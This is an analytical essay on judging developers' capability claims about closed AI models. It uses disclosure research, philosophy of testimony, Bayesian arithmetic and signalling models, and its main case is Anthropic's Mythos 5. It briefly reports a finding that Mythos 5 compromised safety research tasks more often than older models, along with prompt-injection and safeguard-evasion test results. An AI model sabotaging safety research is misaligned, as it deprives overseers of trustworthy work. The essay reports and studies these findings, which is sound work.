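# Standards of evidence for public claims about AI models whose developers disclose little

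## What outsiders are told about closed models, and the kinds of claim they make

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies build such models, and the public learns about them mostly from those companies. When a developer announces that its new model has done something remarkable, journalists, researchers, officials and ordinary citizens have to decide whether to believe the claim, how to word it and what to do about it, usually without any means of checking it. The problem is older than AI. A judge reading a complaint and a traveller taking directions from a stranger also have to weigh statements they cannot verify, and lawyers and philosophers have worked out a good deal about how to do it.

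How much outsiders can check about a model depends first on how much of it they can access. Training a model produces its weights, the long list of numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and the details of training private. An "open" model is usually less open than the name suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the word to mean only that people can download the weights, and none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. Downloadable weights are still much better than none, but the developers of the top models don't offer them. On 1 September 2026, by Mozilla's count, the first four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of ten tests) were closed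 and the next four were open.

Outsiders can send prompts to most closed models through a website or a paid programming interface (an API), but they cannot do so with an unreleased model. For years the standard example of an unreleased model was GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, counted it as the first model since GPT-2 to begin with no public release. Partial release has become less unusual since. In June 2026 Anthropic launched a single set of weights as two products, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted partners. In November OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

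Outsiders can learn a good deal about Mythos 5 by querying Fable 5, except on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, where screening systems pass requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic makes its most striking claims for Mythos 5 in those three areas. The handovers also complicate ordinary testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis recorded handovers on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index.

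### How information gets out

Most people first learn about a new model from its announcement, a short page written to persuade. The developer often also publishes a system card, a document about the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long. Cards can change after publication, so anyone who quotes one should note the version. Two days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that had the wrong model's name on them. In the changelog of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic (2026) withdrew a quotation that it had wrongly credited to the new model instead of an older one.

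The benchmark table is the part that is repeated most widely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the table shows the new model's scores beside its rivals'. Anthropic generally took the rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, so a single row can mix results from tests that different people ran in different ways.

Selected partners supply a fourth kind of information. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took a day to finish a software migration that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Stripe is a separate company with its own reputation, which gives its report some weight, but Anthropic published the report on its own page, next to what it calls "a selection" of customers' comments. Developers don't select what appears in leaks (documents or remarks that reach a reporter without the developer's consent),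 but the reader seldom knows who spoke or what they had seen.

Outsiders may also see a model's published outputs, such as a proof, a software patch or a protein design. These are the best evidence an outsider can get, because a competent person can examine them without knowing anything about the model, but they often appear well after the developer's claims about them. On its launch page, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 trained a genomics model that outperformed one recently published in *Science*, and promises publication "in the coming months".

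### How much is missing

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measurement. It is the latest edition of a yearly index that scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Thirteen companies averaged 40.69, compared with an average of 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall reflects harder questions, because the team had revised the list so that 55 questions were new and only 9 stayed the same. Part of it appears to be a real drop in disclosure, since some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the same edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

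For judging capability claims, a few individual questions matter more than the average score. Twelve of the thirteen companies published capability evaluations, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, also released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which would help a reader judge whether a high score reflects ability or memorization. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about the model itself. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is no more detailed on these basics. It describes the training data in one sentence, as "a proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

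Published scores usually lack their settings as well. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results on 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the developers gave none of these details and the outsiders gave 16.6%. For 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported any result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores diverged beyond a 5% threshold in about half the groups, which is a good reason to treat any lone score as provisional. The collection includes thousands of minor models, so it describes the habits of the whole field more than those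 of the leading laboratories.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Nobody could query either model while the researchers were working, because a US export-control directive had led Anthropic to suspend both. According to the analysis, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal testing frameworks, proprietary evaluation methods, large computing budgets or configurations that the public API does not offer.

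The card contains examples of each. Anthropic ran one coding test on an internal harness (the software that feeds a model its tasks and collects its answers). The mathematics test RiemannBench consists of 25 private problems. By default, Anthropic ran Mythos 5 at maximum reasoning effort and averaged its scores over five trials. On GraphWalks, where the model has to trace links through an enormous list, Anthropic states that the longest version is "not reproducible via the public API" because the problems exceed the API's length limit. In the breadth-first-search part of that test, Mythos 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 34 points on the longest version, which outsiders can't rerun, and by 17 on the shorter one. None of this makes the scores false, and Anthropic deserves some credit for stating the limit plainly. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic disclosed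 more than either about comparisons with rivals and about contamination (test answers leaking into training data).

Simula's sharper complaint is that Anthropic played down regressions beneath a reassuring headline. One example is a finding in the card by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The complaint seems partly fair. The card's executive summary does mention the worsening on self-harm conversations, but after a sentence saying that the models perform much like their predecessors. On prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), the reviewers found the model and its safeguards less effective, while Anthropic's summary picks out the best result yet on one outside benchmark. Both can be true of different tests, but neither is enough to support a general claim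 that Mythos 5 is good or bad at resisting prompt injection.

With the help of 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of what a full report on a benchmark test of chemical and biological capabilities should contain. Its 28 criteria include a sample question, the grading method, a human comparison and the elicitation, which is the effort the testers made to get the model's best performance. The checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can score well if its makers describe it fully.

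In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) then applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including 8 that were met in full, and 7 were met by none. They found no sample question, full details of elicitation, or concrete statement of what result would have overturned the developer's conclusion in any of the reports. The reports date from spring 2025, before the checklist existed, and the researchers chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available.

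One case shows how an omitted detail can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question asked for the single correct answer. A reader of the report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on a harder form that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Nobody hid anything, since OpenAI had named the form it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

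Readers learn least about the terms on which testers worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside bodies on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what testers examined, 0.35 for describing the access and resources testers had, and 0.15 for disclosing how testers were chosen and paid.

### Six kinds of capability claim

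A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do, how often, under what conditions, or compared with what. Announcements combine several of these kinds of claim. To distinguish them, suppose that a developer called Marram has a model, Tern, which it will not release. Tern searches the control software of water pumps for flaws that could stop a pump.

| Kind of claim | Marram's version | What would make it false |
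|---|---|---|
| It happened once | Tern found an unreported flaw in a widely used pump controller. | The flaw does not exist, or someone had already reported it. |
| It happens at a stated rate | Tern finds 60% of the flaws in pump software, with one attempt per program. | Over many such programs, under the same conditions, the share is clearly different. |
| It beats another model or a person | Tern finds more flaws than the rival model Plover, or than a professional auditor. | Plover or the auditor does as well with the same programs, tools and time. |
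| The model did it | Tern found the flaws on its own. | A much weaker model does as well with the same tools, or staff pointed Tern to the right files. |
| The model cannot do it | Tern cannot write a working attack on a pump. | Anyone, with any prompt or tools, gets one working attack out of it. |
| It will have an effect in the world | Tern will halve pump failures within two years. | Failures do not halve, or they would have halved anyway. |

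The word "can" makes many of these claims ambiguous. "Tern can find flaws in pump software" might mean that the model did so once or that it does so reliably. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. A single success is therefore weak evidence of a useful success rate unless the developer also reports the total number of attempts. The same arithmetic weakens claims that a model cannot do something. A model with a true success rate of 1% would still fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, and a determined attacker can try more than 300 times.

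Anthropic's launch page has examples of nearly every kind of claim. The Stripe migration is a single event, but the claim also includes a comparison with two months of work by hand that nobody actually did. "Nine of the 14 protein targets" gives a rate with its denominator, which is good practice, but Anthropic itself judged which drug candidates were "strong", and they were still under investigation. The company's scientists preferred Mythos 5's biological hypotheses to those of older models about 80% of the time. The comparison was blinded, but the page does not give the number of comparisons, and 8 out of 10 would be a much weaker result than 800 out of 1,000.

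Small leads on benchmarks are unreliable. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Anthropic's card lists 84.3% for Fable 5 and 83.4% for GPT-5.5, which was run in OpenAI's own harness. In a different harness, the test's maintainers measured GPT-5.5 at 81%, while Anthropic got 83% with the same harness and effort setting. Two teams running the same model in nominally the same way therefore differed by two points, more than Fable 5's lead. Mythos 5, which most people cannot use, scored 88%, a lead over GPT-5.5 too large for this discrepancy to explain.

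Claims that a model did the work depend on its scaffold, which is the software, tools and instructions that let it carry out a task. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, given protein-design and bioinformatics tools, matched or beat skilled people at protein design with "no human assistance". Giving it tools is reasonable, since human designers use them too. But to find out how much the model contributed, someone would have to run a weaker model in the same scaffold and compare the results. The tenfold speed-up that Anthropic also reports is a separate claim, because it describes the company's own experts working with the model.

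The page's closest claim to inability is that Fable 5's safeguards stop it from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. According to a note under the chart, the evaluations "did not involve attempts to evade safeguards", though Anthropic reports separate tests that did. The chart therefore supports the claim that Fable 5 does not make progress on these tasks when asked directly, but not the much stronger claim that it cannot.

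Predictions about a model's effects depend on factors that testing the model can't measure, including its price, how widely it is used, what competitors and regulators do, and whether anyone does the practical work required, such as fixing pumps. Developers often word these predictions so weakly that almost nothing could refute them. For example, Anthropic writes that such models "have the potential to do profound good", and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this.

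### Believing, repeating, asserting and acting

An outsider who hears that Tern has found a flaw can respond in four ways, which people often confuse when they argue. One is to believe it. Belief is private and comes in degrees, so a researcher may be 80% sure that the flaw is real and have no duty to tell anyone.

Repeating a claim with attribution makes a new claim. "Marram says that Tern found a flaw" is true if Marram said so, even if the flaw is imaginary. This makes attribution easy and useful, but it doesn't excuse everything. Readers forget the attribution, and a prominent headline suggests that the newspaper thinks the original claim has some merit. A reporter also has to include the conditions attached to the original claim. If Marram said that Tern found the flaw after 300 attempts and with an engineer's help, a reporter who leaves that out has misreported Marram.

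Someone who says "Tern found a flaw" without attributing the claim to Marram is vouching for it. If the flaw turns out not to exist, the speaker was wrong, even if they later explain that the claim came from Marram.

Whether to act on a claim depends more on the stakes than on how strongly one believes it. An engineer at a water utility who gives the report a one in ten chance of being true may sensibly cut the pump's remote connection for a week, because that would do far less harm than a stopped pump. The same engineer may be 90% sure that Tern outperforms human auditors and still refuse to dismiss the auditors. Acting on a claim therefore sometimes requires much less evidence than asserting it, and sometimes more. An official who orders the precaution has not said that the flaw exists, and if a reporter asks, the honest answer is that nobody outside Marram knows yet.

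## When a developer's word is a reason to believe

Nobody outside Marram can check whether Tern found the flaw, but Marram's statement that it did is still evidence. It is testimony, a statement taken as a reason to believe what it says. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or their own date of birth rests on testimony, but philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sorts most of them into two camps. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must ultimately rest on something other than testimony, such as the hearer's own observations. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may accept what people say unless there is a reason for doubt.

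A standard example in this debate is a tourist who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The stranger gains nothing by lying and very probably knows the street, and the tourist will discover any mistake within minutes. By contrast, a company announcing an unreleased model gains a great deal if people believe its claims, and people may not discover a mistake for months, if ever.

### What philosophers ask of a hearer

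David Hume gave the classic reductionist account of testimony in *Of Miracles* (1748). He argued that people trust witnesses only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts, and that most people incline towards the truth and feel shame when caught in a lie. Trust should therefore vary with the kind of witness and report. Hume's grounds for suspicion include witnesses who are few, who "have an interest in what they affirm", or who insist too violently. A launch page fits that description fairly well. He gave weight to witnesses with a reputation to lose, testifying about events so public that a lie would be sure to come out. Marram has a reputation to lose, but the risk of exposure varies from claim to claim. The pump controller's maker will soon find out if the reported flaw is imaginary, but a false 60% success rate for Tern might never be exposed if it comes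 from a private set of programs.

*Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010) quotes at length a 1764 passage in which Thomas Reid described two principles in human nature, a propensity to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others say, which he called the principle of credulity. He thought that children believe everything until they meet with deceit, and that experience only limits this trust. In his view, even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, and nobody lies "without some temptation". A company with something to sell always has a temptation to lie, so Reid's account gives less reason to believe its sales claims than a stranger's directions. The temptation is stronger for some claims than for others. Marram, for example, has little to gain by misstating which programs Tern searched but a lot to gain by leaving out the engineer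 who helped.

In 1992 C. A. J. Coady attacked the idea that experience could justify trust in testimony as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out two of his objections. The first is that checking what Alice says usually means asking Bill, and checking Bill means asking Carly, so the checking either goes in a circle or never ends. The second is that nobody has personally checked more than a small fraction of the reports they accept. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* summarises Coady as concluding that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, in many respects on a par with perception and memory. People who refuse to take a developer's word will still have to take the word of reporters, outside testers or rival companies to learn whether the developer's past claims held up. But Coady's argument gives them no particular reason to trust the developer, since testimony can be a basic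 source of knowledge even if some speakers are unreliable.

Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle of 1993, the most generous rule in the debate, lets a hearer accept whatever a speaker presents as true without any evidence about the speaker, provided the hearer understands it and has no stronger reasons against it. Graham writes in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016) that this right can survive even when the speaker is habitually insincere, as long as the hearer has no reason to suspect it. So somebody who reads on a friend's phone that Tern finds flaws in pumps, and has no idea where the text came from, does nothing wrong by believing it. A technology reporter can't use the same defence, because they know who wrote the text and what the writer is selling.

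Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls a general right to trust speakers "an epistemic charter for the gullible". She concedes to Coady that nobody can justify testimony as a whole, but denies that anybody has to. A hearer only needs grounds to think that a particular speaker is sincere in a particular statement and competent on its subject. In Fricker's account, the hearer may presume sincerity while watching for signs of insincerity, but should presume competence only on everyday matters, such as the speaker's name or what she had for breakfast. On anything harder, the hearer needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

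Competence is the most useful of the philosophical tests for company claims, because a developer's competence varies so much from one claim to another. Marram's engineers were present when Tern found the flaw, and nobody is better placed to report it. They know whether Tern beats a professional auditor only if they ran a fair comparison. They have no special competence to predict whether pump failures will halve within two years, however honest they are.

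Fricker would also have the hearer work out why the speaker made the statement, and whether its truth is part of the best explanation. She distinguishes evidence that a statement is false from circumstances that only cancel the hearer's right to presume it is true, a distinction people tend to miss when they argue about hype. A commercial interest only cancels the presumption. Marram's wish to sell Tern makes its word that Tern found a flaw weaker evidence, but doesn't make it any less likely that Tern found one.

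Michaelian (2010, *In defence of gullibility*) objected to Fricker that research on deception suggests hearers who monitor speakers for trustworthiness do no better than hearers who trust blindly. If he is right, people should not put much faith in their sense of whether a chief executive sounded sincere in an interview. The objection has less force against looking up what a company sells and whether its last announcement proved true, because neither check relies on judging sincerity from someone's manner.

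Jennifer Lackey argues that whether a hearer is justified in believing a speaker depends on both of them. To show that an absence of doubt is not enough, she imagines someone finding a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently written in English, which says that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to disbelieve it, but also no reason to believe it without knowing how aliens write or whether they joke. On the two-sided view that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, the hearer needs enough reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. Most people can meet the first condition for a large AI company, since they know far more about it than about aliens, but they cannot control whether the company meets the second. If a bug in Marram's scoring software inflated Tern's results, a careful reporter who believed them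 formed an unjustified belief and could not have known it. That is a good reason to ask how a developer runs its tests as well as whether it is honest.

### Putting a number on an announcement

Fricker advises hearers to keep two estimates apart: how likely the claim is on other grounds, and how far to trust the speaker. A surprising claim shouldn't lower the estimate of the speaker, because the surprise would then count twice. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, keeps them apart automatically:

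posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader gives Marram's claim a probability of 0.3 before the announcement, based on what similar models can do. She thinks Marram would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. The 0.2 covers honest mistakes and wishful scoring as well as lies. Her prior odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. Multiplying them gives odds of about 1.93, which is a probability of 0.66. She now thinks the claim is more likely true than false, but she is still far from sure.

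Her result depends mostly on the 0.2, the chance that Marram would make the announcement even if the claim were false. If she raised it to 0.5, she would end at 0.44. If she thought the announcement equally likely either way, she would stay at 0.3. Nobody can measure this number precisely, but writing it down helps two people see where they disagree. Often they disagree about how a company behaves when it has nothing to report, rather than about the model.

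The prior matters as well. If a claim starts at a probability of 0.01, the same announcement raises it only to about 0.04, and making the claim more likely than not would take a likelihood ratio of more than 99. Hume made the same point about miracles, arguing that testimony can establish one only if its being false would be even more miraculous. He also described an Indian prince who had never seen freezing weather and refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", but the reports were true. Readers whose idea of what AI can do is a few years old risk making the same mistake. They have less excuse than the prince if they treat every claim that a new model beats its predecessor as a marvel, because models have improved so steadily that such claims deserve a high prior.

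Now suppose that a second report arrives. If it is independent and just as good, the reader multiplies by 4.5 again and reaches about 0.90. If it is a news article that rewrites Marram's announcement, she should stay at 0.66. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the proof. The right multiplier for a second report is a ratio that takes the first report as given:

P(second report, given the first, if the claim is true) ÷ P(second report, given the first, if the claim is false)

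An outlet that reprints every announcement has a probability of 1 of repeating a claim whether it is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of a newspaper that covers four in ten of Marram's announcements and picks them by how exciting they are, because the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector, and fifty of them provide no more evidence than one.

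A second source adds evidence only if it might have rejected the claim had it been false. It might have reached its conclusion separately, for instance by examining the pump controller, or it might have started from Marram's account and tested it for weaknesses. Many reports fall in between. For example, a reporter who makes a few calls before publishing might run the story 95% of the time if it were true and 70% if it were false. Her article would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.36 and raise the reader's probability that the claim is true from 0.66 to 0.72.

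The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a hearer could treat experts as independent and count how many agree. Goldman disagreed because people who work in one field are very often influenced by the same third party. His caution is the better default for news about an unreleased model, since almost everyone starts from the same launch page.

People who doubt a claim can double-count evidence too. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* (2026), Cal Newport lists several outside checks that he thinks deflate Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. They include a report by the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, that small, cheap models had recovered much of the same analysis, and an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort. A reader pointed out under the article that the chief executive had been describing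 Fort's experiment.

### Choosing between a developer and its critics

Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, and he listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records. The dispute over Mythos Preview is a fair test of the list because the critics also had interests at stake. Fort founded AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding software flaws. AISLE argued that success at this work depends heavily on the system built around a model, which is what the company sells.

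A layperson usually can't judge the technical steps of an argument, but Goldman thinks she can see whether each side answers the other's points, and may take this as a rough sign of who knows more. He warns against being impressed by speed and polish, which coached witnesses have too. A launch page is polished and gives only the developer's side, so readers can't apply this test until somebody replies. AISLE's record in the exchange that followed is mixed. It had given small models the flawed piece of code directly, often with hints, which is much easier than searching a whole program, but its own report stated this limit. According to a commenter under *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company later published a run that reproduced one Mythos result without steering the model to the right code. The commenter added that the setup did less well at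 reproducing AISLE's own discoveries. If this account is right, AISLE deserves more credit than a critic who only repeats a first result, because it stated a limit and then tried to remove it.

Other experts' agreement counts only to the extent that they are independent, and both sides have supporters who just repeat their claims. A developer's early-access partners have at least seen the model, although the developer chose them. People who share a critic's post because they already distrust AI companies add no evidence to it. Credentials help even less in this dispute, because a degree or a good job shows that someone can run a test properly, and the disagreement is mostly about what people chose to test and report.

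Interests are easier for an outsider to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of company-sponsored ones. Such a difference could greatly weaken good news as evidence. Suppose that half the drugs in each group were poor, and that no study reached an unfavourable conclusion about a good one. Then 90% of the company-sponsored studies of poor drugs reached no unfavourable conclusion, so that result was only about 1.1 times as likely for a good drug as for a poor one. For the nonprofit studies, this likelihood ratio was about 4.2. The assumption that half the drugs were poor may be unfair to the companies, which perhaps paid only for studies of drugs that already looked promising. Good news is also weaker evidence when an AI developer announces only its better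 results.

Critics have interests too. When Fort joined the discussion under the forum post, he disclosed his position at AISLE, which was to his credit. He also cited a Berkeley project that tracks the flaws AI systems have found, and named the four of its eight categories in which AISLE ranked above Anthropic, but he did not say how AISLE ranked in the other four. Critics can also have a reputation to protect, which may discourage a columnist known for puncturing hype from admitting that an announcement was accurate, or a forecaster known for predicting rapid progress from admitting that one was not.

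When both sides have a stake, it helps to find someone who has none and who has judged AI tools both favorably and unfavorably. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used program curl, harshly criticized AI-generated bug reports in the summer of 2025. He changed his mind a few months later, after AI tools began to find real bugs in his code. In May 2026, after a scan of curl with Mythos, he wrote that he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Given his history, he would probably have said so if Mythos had impressed him, so his verdict is meaningful evidence. However, it covers only one program, whose code other AI tools had already examined.

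Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can judge some of an expert's past claims even if they can't judge the present ones, because claims become easier to judge with time. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. Claims about AI often become easy to check much sooner. For example, a software maker publishes the details of a flaw once it has fixed it, and a developer may release a model that it first kept back. Goldman adds that some correct answers are better evidence than others, since someone could get a yes-or-no prediction right by luck but wouldn't find a working repair among thousands of possible ones that way.

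A developer's track record should be judged separately for each kind of claim because, as Fricker points out, a person who is notoriously inaccurate in general can still be right about her own breakfast. A developer might report its benchmark scores accurately for years and be wrong every time about how soon its models will transform medicine, and a single grade for its honesty would not show either pattern.

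### Should outsiders simply ignore the company?

Newport ends his article by proposing that people "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until outsiders have verified them. The forum post is milder. It describes model releases as "advertising designed primarily to attract customers and investors", because billions of dollars have already been spent on each one and billions more might follow, but it also says that not everything in them is false.

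The post's best example is a figure that was repeated without the test conditions. The interviewer Rob Wiblin told his audience that Mythos could turn a bug in the Firefox browser into a working attack 72% of the time. Anthropic had run the test on an imitation of Firefox that lacked some of its critical defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two bugs, which Firefox's makers had since fixed. With those two bugs removed, the full success rate was 4.4%. Anyone who took 72% as the chance of breaking into an ordinary person's browser badly misunderstood the figure.

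Newport's rule is easy to apply, companies can't game it with better public relations, and a reader who follows it will rarely have to take anything back. In Bayesian terms, though, discounting a claim entirely means giving the announcement a likelihood ratio of 1, which assumes the company was equally likely to say the same thing whether or not it was true. This is about right for vague claims, since any developer would make them. It is a strange assumption for a claim that names a particular flaw in a particular product, which the product's maker can check within a week. The obvious fix is to trust some claims more than others, depending on how the developer selects what it says and what it would lose if caught making a false claim.

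Discounting an announcement is also different from disbelieving it. A reader who gives Marram's statement no weight should return to her original estimate of 0.3. She shouldn't drop to 0.05 because Marram "would say that anyway". Sceptical writing about AI quite often treats a reason to discount a claim as a reason to disbelieve it.

In practice, the sceptics use the developer's word when it suits their case. Newport argues that Mythos Preview was an incremental step, and his evidence includes Anthropic's figures for the new model and its predecessor on a security benchmark (83.1% and 66.6%) and its earlier statement that the older model had found more than 500 exploitable flaws. The post's most damaging number, the 4.4%, also came from Anthropic's own test. Both writers were right to use these figures. A reader who discounted everything the company said would have to reject them too, and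 would have a much weaker case against the headline claims.

In a related objection, a commenter under the forum post pointed out that Anthropic had admitted to errors outsiders could hardly have found, such as accidentally training on the written reasoning that people use to monitor a model, and said that advertisers don't usually do this. The commenter also complained that the post was harder on the optimists than on the pessimists, because it described AISLE's experiment as independent although AISLE's business depends on the conclusion. That complaint is fair, and the remedy is to ask everyone the same questions about their interests and methods.

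The same goes for track records, where each camp points to the other's mistakes. The commenter observed that prominent researchers have very confidently announced the fundamental limits of language models ever since the models first appeared, and that their predictions have not done very well. Another participant recalled that many people in the effective altruism movement believed Sam Altman and Elon Musk when they presented OpenAI as a philanthropic research project.

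A simple scoring rule would be fairer than relying on memory. Each person writes down a probability for a claim, and when the truth comes out, their penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the result, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Suppose a sceptic gives every announcement 0.1, a believer gives every one 0.9, and a third person, using the worked example above, gives every one 0.66. If the flaw turns out to be real, the sceptic's penalty is 0.81, the believer's is 0.01 and the third person's is about 0.12. Over a long list of claims, the third person has the lowest total penalty if between about 38% and 78% of the announcements prove true. Outside that range, one of the extreme policies does best, but nobody can know which without a record of the claims and their outcomes.

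The predictions must be ones that could turn out wrong, and these are harder to devise than they seem. One participant in the forum discussion, who thought that the software around a model (its scaffold) mattered more than the model, predicted as a test that within a year many products would search for bugs as deeply as Mythos had. The participant then withdrew the test because this could happen for many reasons, including rapid improvement in the models themselves. A better test would be to predict how many new flaws an older model and Mythos would each find when run with the same scaffold and budget on the same unexamined programs.

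## What selection, silence and penalties reveal

A track record takes years to build, but readers usually have to judge an announcement on the day it appears. They can still ask what the developer would have said if the facts had been worse. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, using simple models in which a speaker knows something the audience doesn't and cares what the audience concludes. The models leave out most of the complexity of real companies, but they show fairly precisely when a statement or a silence carries information.

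### Why free statements stay vague

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender divides the possible truths into ranges and in effect reveals only which range contains the actual one.

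Suppose that Tern's true success rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. Buyers want an accurate estimate, and Marram wants them to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. If buyers believed exact figures, Marram would add 10 points to the true rate. Buyers who knew this would subtract 10, so Marram would add 20, and before long buyers could learn nothing from the figures.

Marram can still make vaguer claims credibly. If it says either "under 30%" or "over 30%", buyers will estimate 15% or 65%, the middle of each band. If the true rate is exactly 30%, Marram would like buyers to believe 40%, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no preference between the two statements. It does better with the low statement if the rate is below 30% and with the high one if the rate is above 30%. It therefore has no reason to lie about whether Tern's rate is above or below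 30%, although it can't credibly say anything more precise.

In this version of the model, the largest possible number of bands is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

where b is the gap between what the sender wants the audience to believe and the truth, as a fraction of the whole range. A gap of 1 point allows seven bands, a gap of 10 points allows two, and a gap of 25 points or more allows only one, which means that the audience learns nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* gives the two extremes. When both sides want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything, and when one side gains exactly what the other loses, the sender's words are worth no more than babble.

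An AI developer is often in a worse position than Marram in the example, because it wants the audience to think as highly of the model as possible, whatever the truth is. Every developer would then choose the words that produce the highest estimate, which is roughly what has happened with "our most capable model yet". But a developer's interests overlap with its customers' on some questions. A company that sells a cheap model and an expensive one doesn't want customers to buy the wrong one and cancel, so its advice about which model suits which job deserves more trust than its praise of either.

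A company that lies usually suffers some penalty, if only embarrassment. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik models the range between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and information that a sender can withhold but not fake. Senders in his model almost always exaggerate, but the audience learns more as the penalties for lying increase.

### When silence means the worst

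In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom examined sellers who can hide information but can't fake it. A mathematical proof is information of this kind. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude. Anthropic could have kept such a proof to itself, but it could not have presented a flawed one as valid for long, because mathematicians can check every step.

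Suppose now that Marram knows what share of Tern's reports describe real flaws, the rest being false alarms. The share is 90, 70, 50, 30 or 10%, and buyers think each is equally likely. Marram can publish the figure with proof or say nothing, and it wants buyers' estimate of the share to be as high as possible.

| Figures Marram might be hiding | Buyers' estimate if Marram is silent | Figure that Marram would now rather publish |
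|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30 or 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 70, 50, 30 or 10% | 40% | 70% |
| 50, 30 or 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 30 or 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | None |

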